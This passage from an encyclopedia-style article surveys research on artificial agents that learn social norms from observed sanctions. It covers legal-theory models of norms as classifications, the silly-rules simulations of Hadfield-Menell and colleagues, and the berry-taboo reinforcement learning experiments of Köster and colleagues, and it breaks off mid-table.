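# Learning social norms from publicly observed sanctions

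## Norms, sanctions and learning agents

Learning social norms from publicly observed sanctions is a problem in multi-agent artificial intelligence, the study of artificial agents that act in a shared environment. An agent joins a group without being told the group's rules. It watches whom the group punishes and for what, infers which behaviour the group disapproves of, and adjusts its own conduct. In some designs, it also punishes others in the same way. The research draws on economics, legal theory and the study of cultural evolution. Experiments range from simple agents that gather berries on a grid to large language models that join communities with hidden rules.

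Suppose a driver moves to a city whose written traffic code she already knows. She soon notices that drivers there honk at anyone who pauses when the light turns green, but not at cars that squeeze through on amber. Within a few weeks she pulls away faster, and she may have started honking at slow starters herself.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, use honking to explain what a sanction is. The noise is unpleasant, but a honk hurts mainly because drivers know, and know that other drivers know, that it is a rebuke. The target may feel guilty or insulted, and either feeling is enough for the honk to work as a sanction. Drivers also honk to warn of danger, so a single honk can be ambiguous, though the situation usually makes the meaning clear.

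A *norm* is a group's shared classification of behaviour as approved or disapproved, backed by sanctions. A *sanction* is an act by which one agent shows disapproval of another, usually in a way that harms the target. Praise and reward can have similar effects, but most of the research concerns negative sanctions. *Compliance* is avoiding what the group disapproves of, and *enforcement* is sanctioning others for it. The new driver started complying before starting to enforce. *Third-party punishment* is punishment by an agent whom the violation did not harm, such as a honk from someone whom the dawdler did not delay.

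### Norms as classifications

Much of the later work on agents starts from an idea in legal theory. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, treat social norms as a community's evaluations of behaviour as good or bad. The evaluations are social because people expect any typical member of the community to share them, whatever that member thinks in private. Hadfield and Weingast call the institutions that issue these labels classifiers, a term borrowed from machine learning, where a classifier is a function that sorts data into categories, as a spam filter sorts mail into spam and not spam.

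Their main interest is law, which they define without reference to police or even a state. In their account, order depends on decentralized punishment, in which ordinary people refuse to trade with an offender, shun him or spoil his reputation. The difficulty is getting people to punish together. A model they first set out in *What is Law?* (2012) has two buyers and one seller who meet repeatedly. In each period the seller can gain at a buyer's expense. Each buyer has a private view of which such acts breach the contract, and can respond only by refusing to trade in the next period. A boycott deters the seller only when both buyers take part.

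Both buyers can see everything the seller does, but they need a public classification to give them a common way of labeling acts as breaches or not. The classification will rarely match either buyer's own view exactly. A buyer will still join a boycott, even on the other's behalf, if the classification deters the things she cares about often enough to outweigh the trade she gives up. If either buyer decides this isn't worthwhile, deterrence collapses. Each also has to be confident that the other interprets the classification the same way, and so, Hadfield and Weingast argue, the arrangement fails at much lower levels of noise than one person's tolerance for uncertainty would suggest.

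Their buyers can consult an institution such as a court, or the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland. The new driver has no such institution and must infer the labels from the honking. Her own opinion of amber lights helps her little, because she has to predict what other people will punish.

### What a sanction changes

Groups most need norms when each member's interest conflicts with the group's, a situation researchers call a social dilemma. Vinitsky and colleagues, following the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver, distinguish two problems in such dilemmas. In the *start-up problem*, nobody contributes because everyone expects too few others to contribute. In the *free-rider problem*, enough people already contribute, and each would gain by leaving the work to the rest.

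In an invented example, five farmers share a silted canal, and digging for a day lowers a farmer's payoff by 4. If fewer than three dig, no water comes through. If three dig, every farmer gets water worth 10, including those who didn't dig. The water is worth 12 to each farmer if four dig, and 14 if all five do.

| Others who dig | Payoff from digging | Payoff from staying home | Staying home, with a sanction of 5 |
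|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −5 |
| 1 | −4 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | −5 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 7 |

The first two rows show the start-up problem, where a farmer who digs alone or with one other loses a day and gets nothing in return. The last two show the free-rider problem, where a farmer gets 2 more by staying home than by digging. A farmer gains by joining in only when exactly two others dig. Yet all five would be better off if they all dug (10 each) than if nobody did.

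If anyone who stays home suffers a sanction worth 5, digging becomes the better choice in every row. A sanction of 3 would make free riding unprofitable, but a farmer who expected nobody else to dig would still rather take the punishment than dig. The start-up rows also pose a problem, because when nobody digs, it is hard to see who would do the punishing.

A norm can also help people coordinate without changing anyone's payoff much. Suppose the village has a second silted canal and only enough labour to clear one. Everyone digging at the upper canal is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone, and so is everyone digging at the lower. The farmers need to settle on the same canal, and they may well disagree about which they would like. If it is common knowledge that villagers disapprove of digging at the lower canal, each farmer knows the others will be at the upper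 one, and hardly anyone needs punishing. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that norms often make cooperation worthwhile and select one form of it at the same time.

*A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) makes a similar distinction between conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, and "essential" norms, such as not littering, where private and common interests conflict. In this scheme, conventions emerge without enforcement. Under the definition of a norm above, however, driving on the right is a norm only to the extent that people sanction driving on the left.

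### Punishment can stabilize almost anything

The sanction would make every farmer dig even if the canal carried no water. A farmer who digs a useless ditch ends the day at −4, while one who stays home and suffers the sanction ends at −5.

This doesn't explain why anyone punishes, since punishing is itself a burden. People who comply but leave the punishing to others are *second-order free riders*, and they do better than those who punish. In 1992, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson addressed this question with two evolutionary models, which *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) describes and criticizes. In the simpler model, punishment induces free riders to cooperate. If punishers gain more from the extra cooperation in the long run than they lose by punishing, the population settles into a mixture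 of cooperators who punish, cooperators who don't, and free riders. Otherwise, punishment and cooperation both die out.

In the other model, punishers also punish cooperators who fail to punish, which removes the advantage of second-order free riding. In the ditch-digging village, a farmer who declined to punish an idler would also lose 5, so he has the same reason to enforce the rule as to obey it. Boyd and Richerson concluded that this kind of punishment can stabilize any behaviour, cooperative or not, because the argument doesn't depend on what the rule requires. The examples in *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* (2022) include food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, use the result to explain why communities facing the same problem so often have different institutions. They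 argue that competition between groups is needed to favour the beneficial norms over the rest.

Krasnow and colleagues doubt that real people punish non-punishers as the second model assumes. In their simulations, with groups of 5 to 25 agents over 10,000 generations, agents punish free riders only some of the time, and punished agents then cooperate when the punisher is present. Cooperation evolves without any selection between groups. This is good evidence that punishment can sustain cooperation on weaker assumptions than those of Boyd and Richerson's second model. It has less bearing on whether punishment can sustain useless or harmful rules, because the simulated agents could not punish cooperators. The "anything" result is best taken as a claim about what is possible once people punish both violators and those who fail to punish them.

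When an agent that learns from sanctions sees a group punish a behaviour, it gets evidence that the group has a norm against that behaviour, but only weak evidence that the behaviour does any harm. The norm may protect people, injure them, or be what later researchers call a silly rule, one whose observance makes no direct difference to anyone's welfare.

### Agents that learn from reward

Many of the agents in this research use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical score. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which may be zero or negative. Its *policy* is the rule that turns its observations so far into a probability for each action. In the systems discussed here, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

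The agent tries to maximize its reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. If it receives r₀ now, r₁ at the next step and so on, its discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as the same reward now. An agent with a low γ gives little weight to later punishment, so it will take a berry now even if it is punished for it later.

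Discounting sets the weight of a late reward or loss, but the agent still has to work out which of its earlier actions caused it, a problem called *credit assignment*. A driver who hears a honk may wonder whether it was for her speed, for the indicator she forgot three seconds ago, or for somebody else. A reinforcement learner has to work this out mostly by repetition. If one action repeatedly precedes the loss while the surrounding details vary, the learner gradually stops taking that action. This takes more repetitions when the delay is longer and more happens in between.

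The standard description of several learners in one environment is a *Markov game*. At each moment the game is in some state. Player i receives its own partial observation of that state, oᵢ, and chooses an action, aᵢ. The players' joint action and chance determine the next state, and each player then receives its own reward, rᵢ. One player's gain need not be another's loss, so cooperation is possible. Each player's environment also changes as the others learn, because their policies are part of it.

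An ordinary Markov game does not distinguish disapproval from any other loss. Vinitsky and colleagues add this distinction by stipulating that certain events are sanctions and that all players know which events these are. In the version with public sanctions, every player also learns who sanctioned whom and in what situation.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran their experiments in Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games that DeepMind released in 2021. The games take place on a two-dimensional grid, where each player sees only its own surroundings and shares the world with others who want some of the same things. In some of the games, players face a social dilemma over a common resource, such as a crop of berries. In the games they used, a player can punish another by hitting it with a short-range "zapping" beam. The beam's use is ambiguous because a player can also use it to knock a rival away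 from a berry.

### Three sources of evidence about a norm

An agent can learn about a norm by being sanctioned, by seeing others sanctioned, or by noticing which conduct goes unsanctioned.

The most direct way for an agent to learn from sanctions is to be sanctioned itself. A reinforcement learner can do this without any concept of a norm, because it learns to avoid actions that lead to losses. But it has to suffer those losses to learn, it learns only about conduct it has tried, and it must work out which of its actions led to each loss (the credit assignment problem). Learning to comply in this way also gives it no reason to punish others.

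By watching others, an agent can learn from far more behaviour than it could try itself, without being punished for any of it. How much more depends on what the agent can see. Vinitsky and colleagues contrast a driver who hears only nearby honking with one who can consult a database fed by every car's dash-cam and microphone. But a bystander's own reward doesn't change when someone else is punished, so nothing in the usual training signal marks the event as important. One remedy is to give the agent a separate component that learns to predict what the group will punish.

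Another approach is to drop reward from the explanation. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) model people on language models, so that people act by predicting what someone like them would do in a situation like this one. A sanction is then information that shifts the prediction. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister never hears of it, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers ought to behave. Leibo and colleagues grant that incentives matter, but they object that theories built on reward depend on numbers the modeller has to choose, and that small changes in those numbers can reverse the result, as the choice between a sanction of 3 and a sanction of 5 does for the farmers. Their own claim that newcomers will adopt a population's existing norms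 by observing its sanctions is still a conjecture that experiments have to test.

Unpunished conduct is the most plentiful evidence about norms and the easiest to misread. Vinitsky and colleagues define a *sanctioning opportunity* as a moment when one agent could sanction another, and they count punishment as disapproval and its absence as approval. On the road, each moment that a driver is within earshot of another and doesn't honk counts as approval. A learner needs unpunished cases for comparison, because punishments alone would not show which feature of the conduct provoked them. But any single case is weak evidence, since the other driver may not have been looking or may have left the honking to someone else. Where everybody complies, the forbidden act never occurs, so the learner cannot observe whether it is punished.

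## 2018–2019: Arbitrary rules as evidence that a group enforces its rules

Societies spend a good deal of effort on rules that hurt nobody when broken, such as rules about what colour to wear to a funeral, what to eat, and which hand to eat with. Most people are naturally right-handed, and in a society with few specialized tools it rarely matters to anyone else which hand a person uses. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) point out in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* that many cultures nevertheless treat the right hand as pure or polite and the left as weak or evil.

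Boyd and Richerson's second model, in which people also punish those who fail to punish, shows how an arbitrary rule could last but not why societies have so many. Obeying and enforcing each rule takes effort, so one would expect groups to keep only a few.

### Badges and by-products

One explanation is that arbitrary rules are easy ways to show group membership. They are a poor guide to whom to help, because a cheat can follow them too, take the help and give none. The explanation works better where people need to coordinate. Two hunters who share a rule for dividing meat coordinate more easily than two who don't, so neither gains by pretending to belong to another group. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* adds that where groups are hostile, clear signs of membership can protect people from mistaken attack by their own side.

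The evidence for badges is mixed. In *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms*, Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez (2022) gave people visible markers and had them play a game in which each chose between two options and did best by matching the other. In almost every session, the whole population settled on one option and ignored the markers. This counts against the idea that badges create separate norms, though they might still be useful to groups whose norms already differ. According to *Limited Scope for Group Coordination in Stylistic Variations of Kolam Art*, other laboratory experiments support the link between badges and coordination, while field evidence is more ambiguous.

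A different explanation is that arbitrary rules are by-products of handing down useful ones. Each generation inherits much knowledge that it can't easily check, such as which plants are poisonous. If nobody knows which parts of a practice matter, it is safest to copy all of it, including the useless parts. Children tend to copy even pointless actions, which fits this explanation.

The best case study is Henrich and Henrich's (2010) *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, on food taboos for pregnant and breastfeeding women in three villages on Yasawa Island, Fiji. Large reef fish there can carry ciguatera, a toxin that builds up along the food chain. More than 87% of the women identified the risky species on the researchers' checklist, including moray eel and barracuda, as taboo during pregnancy. Women's rate of fish poisoning was 7% a year in ordinary adult life, 4.3% during pregnancy and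 2.7% while breastfeeding. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that other factors might explain part of the difference.

The women could not have worked out the taboos from experience. When asked what would happen to the baby if a mother ate a forbidden fish, most named some harm to its health, but the harms ranged from rough skin to smelly joints. Others didn't know or said that nothing would happen. Most expected the community to be angry with the mother, and Henrich and Henrich report in a supplement that the women spoke of people going to advise or scold her, often warning that she could hurt the baby. The women agreed much more about the rule, and about the anger at anyone who broke it, than about how the fish would affect the baby.

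Between about 13% and 37% of the women also listed foods outside this toxic group, such as octopus and freshwater eel. Henrich and Henrich suspect that women who had heard conflicting things about freshwater eels extended the moray taboo to them. As the researchers predicted, women who avoided freshwater eels agreed less with the majority about the other foods (87% agreement, against 93%). This is good evidence of how a pointless taboo can start, but weaker evidence of how a whole group comes to enforce one, because none of these extra taboos had majority support.

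Some enforcement may not need to be explained by its benefits. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that unfamiliar behaviour makes people uncomfortable, and therefore less friendly towards whoever is doing it. This could keep any established custom going, and it is compatible with both of the other accounts.

### Important rules and silly rules

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) offer a further explanation in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, first circulated in 2018. They argue that arbitrary rules show people whether their group still enforces its rules. This is the explanation that connects arbitrary rules with learning from sanctions.

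They call a rule *important* if one agent's following it directly benefits another agent. A speed limit is important because it makes other road users less likely to be hurt. A rule is *silly* if following it gives nobody else any direct material benefit, such as a requirement to cover one's head in public. A bare head may offend people, and they may punish it, but it has no other consequences. Later experiments also count a ban on eating poison as important, although it protects the eater, so the wider test is whether following the rule directly affects anyone's welfare. Calling a rule silly is not a judgement on what it means to the people who live by it.

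Their example comes from ethnographers' descriptions of arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season, people carried 402 arrows but used only nine, and they shot most of the game with a shotgun. An artificial agent that learned to make arrows by watching, and kept only the steps that help an arrow fly, would drop much of this.

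One Awá man makes arrows 2.3 metres long, instead of the usual 1.4 to 1.7, and decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialize with the rest of the village. Their mockery is evidence that his arrows break an Awá norm. His isolation is weaker evidence, because the ethnographers describe the arrows as "another sign" of his estrangement from Awá life, which may have had other causes.

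### What the members don't know

The model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues builds on the boycott model of Hadfield and Weingast, in which punishment works only if others join in. All group members know the rules but don't know how many of the others will punish a violation.

Each member has a fixed type, *t*. A punisher (*t* = 1) always punishes violations that she witnesses as a bystander, and a non-punisher (*t* = 0) never does. The proportion of punishers in the group is θ. Each period then runs as follows:

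1. Each member decides whether to take part. Anyone who opts out gets 0.
2. The rest meet in random pairs, and chance picks the rule that governs each encounter.
3. Punishers signal that they will punish a violation, and everyone sees the signals.
4. Chance makes one of the pair the potential victim and the other the bystander, and both learn whether the rule is important or silly.
5. An outsider, whom the model calls a scofflaw, obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.

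Under an important rule, the victim gets *R* if the bystander is a punisher and −*R* if not. Under a silly rule, the victim gets 0 either way. A bystander gains nothing from the encounter, and one who is a punisher loses *c* by signalling.

In this model, scofflaws offend only in front of non-punishers, so no bystander ever has to carry out a punishment. Members learn from the signals instead, which avoids the problem that sanctions become rare when enforcement works.

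A member's belief about θ consists of two running counts, α for punishers and β for non-punishers. She starts with α₀ and β₀, as if she had already met that many of each, and adds one to the appropriate count after every encounter. She estimates the chance that the next bystander is a punisher as α/(α + β). (This is Bayesian updating of a beta prior.) Starting counts of 30 and 20 give an estimate of 0.6, as do starting counts of 1.2 and 0.8, but meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate to 0.59 in the first case and to 0.4 in the second.

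Ignoring the cost of signalling, a member benefits from belonging to the group if more than half its members are punishers, because a potential victim's expected payoff under an important rule is (2θ − 1)*R*. A member whose estimate of θ falls slightly below one half may stay for a while, because the next few encounters could show that her estimate was too low. Once she leaves, she observes no more encounters, so her estimate stays the same and she never returns. Her choice of when to leave is therefore an optimal stopping problem.

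### What a silly rule adds

A member has nothing at stake in an encounter under a silly rule except the loss from signalling, but learns whether one more person is a punisher. The density, *d*, is the proportion of encounters that silly rules govern. These encounters are added to the important ones rather than replacing them, so there are on average 1/(1 − *d*) encounters in total for each important one.

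To keep the comparison fair, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adjust the discount factor γ so that the value of all future important encounters stays the same at every density:

γ_d = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − γ)

In a group with no silly rules and γ = 0.95, if each important encounter is worth *v* on average, the future is worth *v*/(1 − 0.95), or 20*v*. At a silly-rule density of 0.8, encounters come five times as often and γ_d is 0.99. Only a fifth of them are important, so the future is worth 0.2*v*/(1 − 0.99), which is again 20*v*. Any advantage of silly rules must therefore come from information.

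In this invented example, two groups each have 60% punishers, and members of both start with the weak belief 1.2:0.8. A member of one group sees one enforcement occasion per period, always under an important rule (*d* = 0). A member of the other sees five, of which on average one is under an important rule (*d* = 0.8). The spread in the table is the standard deviation of a member's belief about θ if 60% of the people she has met were punishers. The other columns give the probability that her estimate is below one half by chance, assuming she has stayed to watch.

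| Periods | Spread, one occasion | Spread, five occasions | Estimate below half, one occasion | Estimate below half, five occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 32% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 17% | 6% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 13% | 2% |

After five periods, the member who sees five occasions per period is more certain than the other member is after twenty. She has taken no greater risk, because both have faced about the same number of important encounters.

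If signalling does not reduce members' payoffs, more silly rules are always better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that as the density of silly rules, *d*, approaches 1, the value of perfect information (what a member would gain from being told θ) falls to zero. Their proof imagines a member who watches 1/√(1 − *d*) encounters and then decides permanently whether to stay. At a density of 0.99 she watches ten encounters, of which 0.1 on average are important. At 0.9999 she watches a hundred, of which 0.01 on average are important. In the limit, she learns θ before she faces an important encounter.

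### Calm, panic and real decline

Signalling does reduce payoffs in the simulations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran 1,000 groups for each setting, with 100 members per group at the start and *R* set to 1. Each time step contained an average of one important encounter per member, whatever the density. A group counted as surviving while it had at least two members.

In the calm condition, 60% of members are punishers and everyone is fairly sure of it (30:20). Silly rules only harm these groups. At a signalling cost of 0.02, groups with a high density of silly rules collapse quickly, while those with the lowest density keep their size throughout. As the cost falls, groups with a higher density of silly rules begin to survive.

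The payoffs suggest how high the density *d* can go before punishers have reason to leave. A punisher who is sure of θ expects to gain (1 − *d*)(2θ − 1)*R* when she is the potential victim and lose *c* when she is the bystander. The two roles are equally likely, so she gains by staying only if (1 − *d*)(2θ − 1)*R* is larger than *c*. With these parameters, *c* has to be below 0.2(1 − *d*). If *c* is 0.02, this holds until the density reaches 0.9, and if *c* is 0.0005, it holds until the density reaches 0.9975. Non-punishers don't lose *c*, so punishers have reason to leave first, which makes the group worse for everyone still in it.

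In the next condition, members lose confidence even though the proportion of punishers is still 60%. Their beliefs start at 1.2:0.8. Silly rules now help if signalling is little burden. About 75% of the groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 survive for 250 steps, with an average of 50 members, about half their original size. Groups with fewer silly rules survive less often, and those that do survive lose most of their members before they stabilize.

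In the last condition, members hold the same weak belief, and the share of punishers really does fall, to 40%, so members would do better to leave. Groups with many silly rules mostly collapse within a few steps, while groups with fewer take much longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this adaptability, which is fair only because members in the model have a safe alternative and no way to repair the group. Where people can't leave, or could persuade others to start punishing again, a quick collapse might be the worse outcome.

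Gillian Hadfield, one of the three, put the question that silly rules help people answer more simply in a talk of 2020: ["Are we still playing the game this way, or what?"](The words appear in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*.)

### How cheap, and how telling?

The simulations support the claim that silly rules can stabilise a group whose members have begun to doubt it, if the rules impose little burden. They don't establish that the burden of real silly rules is small enough. The model includes only the burden of signalling on the punisher, and leaves out any burden on the people who obey or break the rules, who are outsiders. In a real group, members also have to follow the rules themselves. If even part of the Awá men's four hours a day goes on smoking feathers and making surplus arrows, that is a lot of time to spend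 finding out whether other members still care about the rules.

Silly rules burden a group all the time but help it only when confidence in enforcement is shaken. None of the simulations includes a long calm followed by a shock, so the results don't show how often shocks would have to occur for the rules to be worth keeping.

The argument also depends on enforcement of silly rules predicting enforcement of important ones. This holds in the model because a single type *t* governs a member's conduct under every rule. Real people may be less consistent. Someone who sneers at the wrong shoes at a funeral may ignore a theft, particularly if the thief is dangerous. If the two kinds of enforcement were unrelated, members would learn nothing useful from silly rules but would still be burdened by them. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines the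 related question of whether people who watch some violations being punished apply the same principles to new ones.

These two requirements are in tension. The easier and safer it is to punish a breach of a silly rule, the less we learn from it about who would take a risk to punish a breach of a serious one. The model avoids this problem by using the same *c* for both. The argument is therefore most convincing where punishment takes little effort or risk whatever the offence, as with gossip or a refusal to trade, and least convincing where enforcing the important rules takes courage.

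This explanation has one advantage over the badge explanation, since it would apply even to a group with no neighbours. But the simulations fix the number of silly rules in advance, so they can't show that groups acquire such rules because of the information they provide. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) proposes only that silly rules "may" emerge because they make groups more robust. Köster and colleagues later suggested that silly rules also benefit a group by giving it practice in punishing.

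The members of these simulated groups know every rule and which ones are silly. A newcomer knows neither, and a scolding over shoes looks much like a scolding over theft. The behavior a group expects can also change. Hadfield observed in the same talk that wearing a mask in public had become important, though a year earlier it would have broken an unspoken rule.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two mistakes that an artificial agent could make if it didn't distinguish silly rules from important ones. It might expect all rules to vary equally from place to place, even though speeding rules usually differ for a good reason and dress codes may not. And when it couldn't obey every rule, it might compromise on all of them equally instead of giving up the silly ones first. But they also warn that if large numbers of self-driving cars ignored silly rules, human drivers would have fewer chances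 to see whether anyone still enforces the rules of the road.

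## 2020–2022: Agents that learn food taboos by being punished

In the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, group members know every rule and need no skill to punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, built a game in which agents start from nothing and learn by trial and error which actions bring punishment and how to punish others. To punish, an agent has to spot an offender, get close enough and hit the right target. Groups learned to avoid a poisonous berry sooner when a harmless berry was also taboo. Köster and colleagues argue that silly rules like this one give agents practice in punishing, whereas in the earlier model they gave members information about who would punish.

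The game is about delayed harm. The 2020 preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, gives a human example. Cooks in some Latin American groups add a handful of ash to the pot when they prepare maize, which helps the body absorb niacin. Too little niacin can cause pellagra, a disease that causes diarrhoea, dermatitis and dementia and can be fatal. The cooks can generally explain the ash only as tradition. A cook who left it out would be unlikely to trace a later illness to the omission, but she would soon notice if her neighbours scolded her.

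### The berry game

Each population has twelve agents. Every agent has its own neural network, which starts with random settings and learns only from that agent's experience. For each episode of 1,000 time steps, the program picks eight of the twelve at random and puts them in a small rectangular world full of berries. An agent sees a square patch of coloured pixels centred on itself, a little under half as wide as the world. It can move, turn and fire a "punishing beam" at a nearby agent. It has no built-in notion of a rule, an offence or a punishment.

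Berries come in 24 colours, and eating one earns 4 points. Pink berries also earn 4 points, but they are poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, the agent starts earning only 1 point per berry. Colour is the only sign that a berry is poisonous. Berries regrow so quickly that agents hardly compete for them, so this is not a social dilemma like that of the farmers and their canal. Avoiding pink berries is in each agent's own interest, but an agent may not find out that they are poisonous.

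Köster and colleagues trained separate populations under three conditions:

- *No rules*: no berry is taboo.
- *Important rule*: the poisonous berry is taboo.
- *Silly rule*: the poisonous berry and one harmless type are both taboo.

After an agent eats a taboo berry, the other agents see it marked in a different colour until one of them punishes it. The agent can't see its own mark because that would trivially solve the credit assignment problem, as Köster and colleagues explain in their 2021 manuscript. It has to infer what is taboo from being punished.

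When one agent fires the beam at another, the punisher loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If the target is marked, the punisher also receives 35 points.

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Every punishment lowers the group's total reward, and a mistaken one lowers it by nearly three times as much as a correct one. A taboo can raise the total only if the agents gain more from avoiding poison than they lose by punishing each other.

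### When punishing and complying pay

If an agent fires at whoever is in range and a share *p* of its targets are marked, each shot earns it 15*p* − 20(1 − *p*) points on average. This is above zero only if *p* is more than 4/7, or about 57%. An agent that can't yet tell marked players from unmarked ones therefore scores higher by not firing, unless most of the others are marked.

Once it can tell them apart, a marked player is worth 15 points, nearly as much as four berries. But chasing takes time. If an agent normally eats a berry every five steps, it earns 0.8 points a step by foraging, so a chase is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than about 19 steps. A poisoned agent earns a quarter as much from foraging and could afford to chase for 75. (The foraging rate is invented, but the comparison holds at any rate: poisoned agents give up less by punishing.)

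An agent that eats the harmless taboo berry gains 4 points, but loses 35 if someone punishes it. It does better to leave the berry alone if the chance of punishment is above 4/35, or about 11%. The threshold is lower if there is another berry close by, since the agent then gives up very little. Delayed punishment raises the threshold because the agents discount future rewards and losses. With their discount factor of 0.99, a punishment 50 steps away counts for 61% as much as an immediate one, and the threshold rises to 19%.

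Even a loss 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, so an agent that had learned what the poison does would avoid the pink berry. If the agent eats one berry every ten steps, it loses 3 points on each of them once the poison sets in. The discounted total of those losses is about 11 points, compared with the 4 points it earned by eating the pink berry. The harder problem is tracing the loss to the pink berry, because in this example the agent has eaten nine or ten other berries in the meantime and may also have been in several fights.

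### What the agents learned

Training lasted a billion time steps, or about a million episodes for each agent. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations in each of the two conditions with taboos and 5 in the condition without taboos.

Without a taboo, the agents did not learn to avoid the poison, and the time they spent poisoned did not decline. Köster and colleagues conclude that the credit assignment problem is too hard in this case. That is true of these agents, but their training method makes the problem especially hard. Their networks learn from stretches of 100 steps, so a pink berry and the loss it causes never fall within the same stretch. A network could still connect the two by remembering the berry and learning to expect less reward afterwards, but these networks did not. A different kind of learner might rely less on punishment by other agents to learn to avoid the poison.

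Agents in groups with a taboo learned to avoid the poison. After the initial learning period, groups in both taboo conditions also earned more in total than groups without rules, even after subtracting what they lost through punishment.

Agents learned the skills in a definite order. They first stopped punishing unmarked players, and did so fastest where there were no taboos and punishing was never rewarded. Where there were taboos, they then punished marked players more and more often. Finally, these punishments became less frequent, and agents ate fewer taboo berries. Agents also spent less and less time marked. Punishment removes the mark, so this alone could have meant that others were punishing them sooner, but the drop in taboo berries shows that they had started to comply.

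Groups with the silly rule went through the same stages, but with larger swings. At first they ate more taboo berries, as one would expect with twice as many in the world, and punished each other more. Both numbers then fell faster than in groups with only the important rule, and were lower late in training even though the agents had two kinds of taboo berry to avoid instead of one.

To compare total earnings, Köster and colleagues divided training into ten time bins. Groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth bins, with *p*-values of 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022. Because making ten comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, a standard correction lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.005, and only the fourth and fifth bins pass. The difference in the fourth bin was large; the test statistics imply that it was about 1.4 times the standard deviation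 among populations in the same condition. Since the same populations appear in each bin, the two results are better read as evidence of one advantage in the middle of training than as separate confirmations.

### Why a second taboo might help

Köster and colleagues attribute the result to a difference between learning to enforce and learning to comply. To punish a marked player, an agent has to notice it, follow it, aim the beam and fire. These steps are the same whichever berry the offender ate, so practice in punishing one offence improves an agent's punishment of the other. Compliance doesn't carry over, because learning to avoid pink berries teaches an agent nothing about which other colour is taboo.

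The harmless taboo therefore helps agents learn about pink berries only indirectly, by making other agents better at punishing. In an invented example, eight agents each eat 60 berries in an episode, choosing at random among 24 equally common types. They commit 20 violations if only pink berries are taboo and 40 if a second type is too, but 20 of those 40 still involve pink berries. If agents punish a tenth of violations, they punish pink-eating twice in either case.

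But the group with two taboos has had twice as much practice at punishing. Suppose that after a while it punishes 30% of violations, while the other group punishes 20%. Agents in the first group now suffer six punishments for eating pink berries, and those in the second suffer four. Agents in the first group also suffer six for eating something harmless, and those six punishments lose the group 120 points, as much as 30 healthy berries are worth. The silly rule is worth having only if faster learning about pink berries makes up for this loss.

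Practice makes punishment faster as well as more frequent. A skilled punisher reaches an offender before it has eaten many other berries, so the offender can more easily tell which berry it was punished for. Speed and certainty of punishment are both known to help trial-and-error learners with credit assignment.

A model in which agents only choose whether to punish could not produce this effect. In DeepMind's January 2022 summary, Köster and colleagues contrast their method with game theory, where a payoff matrix lists what each player receives for every combination of choices, so the modeller has to know in advance how choices produce payoffs. In the berry game, an agent that would profit from punishing may lack the skill to do it. As an example of what such simulations can capture, they cite an earlier one in which agents learned to take turns cleaning a river. The environment allowed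 other solutions, such as dividing up the territory, but the agents settled on the same one as human players.

### Early punishment and later poisoning

If the explanation is right, populations that punish more early in training should spend less time poisoned later. Köster and colleagues compared punishment during the first fifth of training with time spent poisoned during the second fifth. They then tested individual agents in isolation to look for the same pattern.

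For these tests, they copied each agent at 20 points during training and put each copy in a room that was empty except for one berry or one other player. They measured how long the agent took to eat the berry or fire at the player, up to 30 steps, and repeated each test 20 times. The agents did not learn during the tests, so the results reflect only their earlier training.

Agents from both taboo conditions avoided the pink berry, and those from the silly-rule condition avoided it more. The silly-rule agents also avoided the harmless taboo berry and were quicker to punish a marked player. Every agent in the empty room faced the same object at the same distance, which makes these results easier to interpret than those from the full game. There, an agent might spend less time poisoned because it moved slowly and ate little, or punish more often because more offenders were around.

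The table gives the correlation between early punishing and the later outcome across the 15 populations in each condition. A value of −1 would mean that populations that punished more early on did better later, in exact proportion.

| Later outcome | Important rule only | With silly rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent poisoned in the full game | −0.79 (*p* = 0.0004) | −0.39 (*p* = 0.15) |
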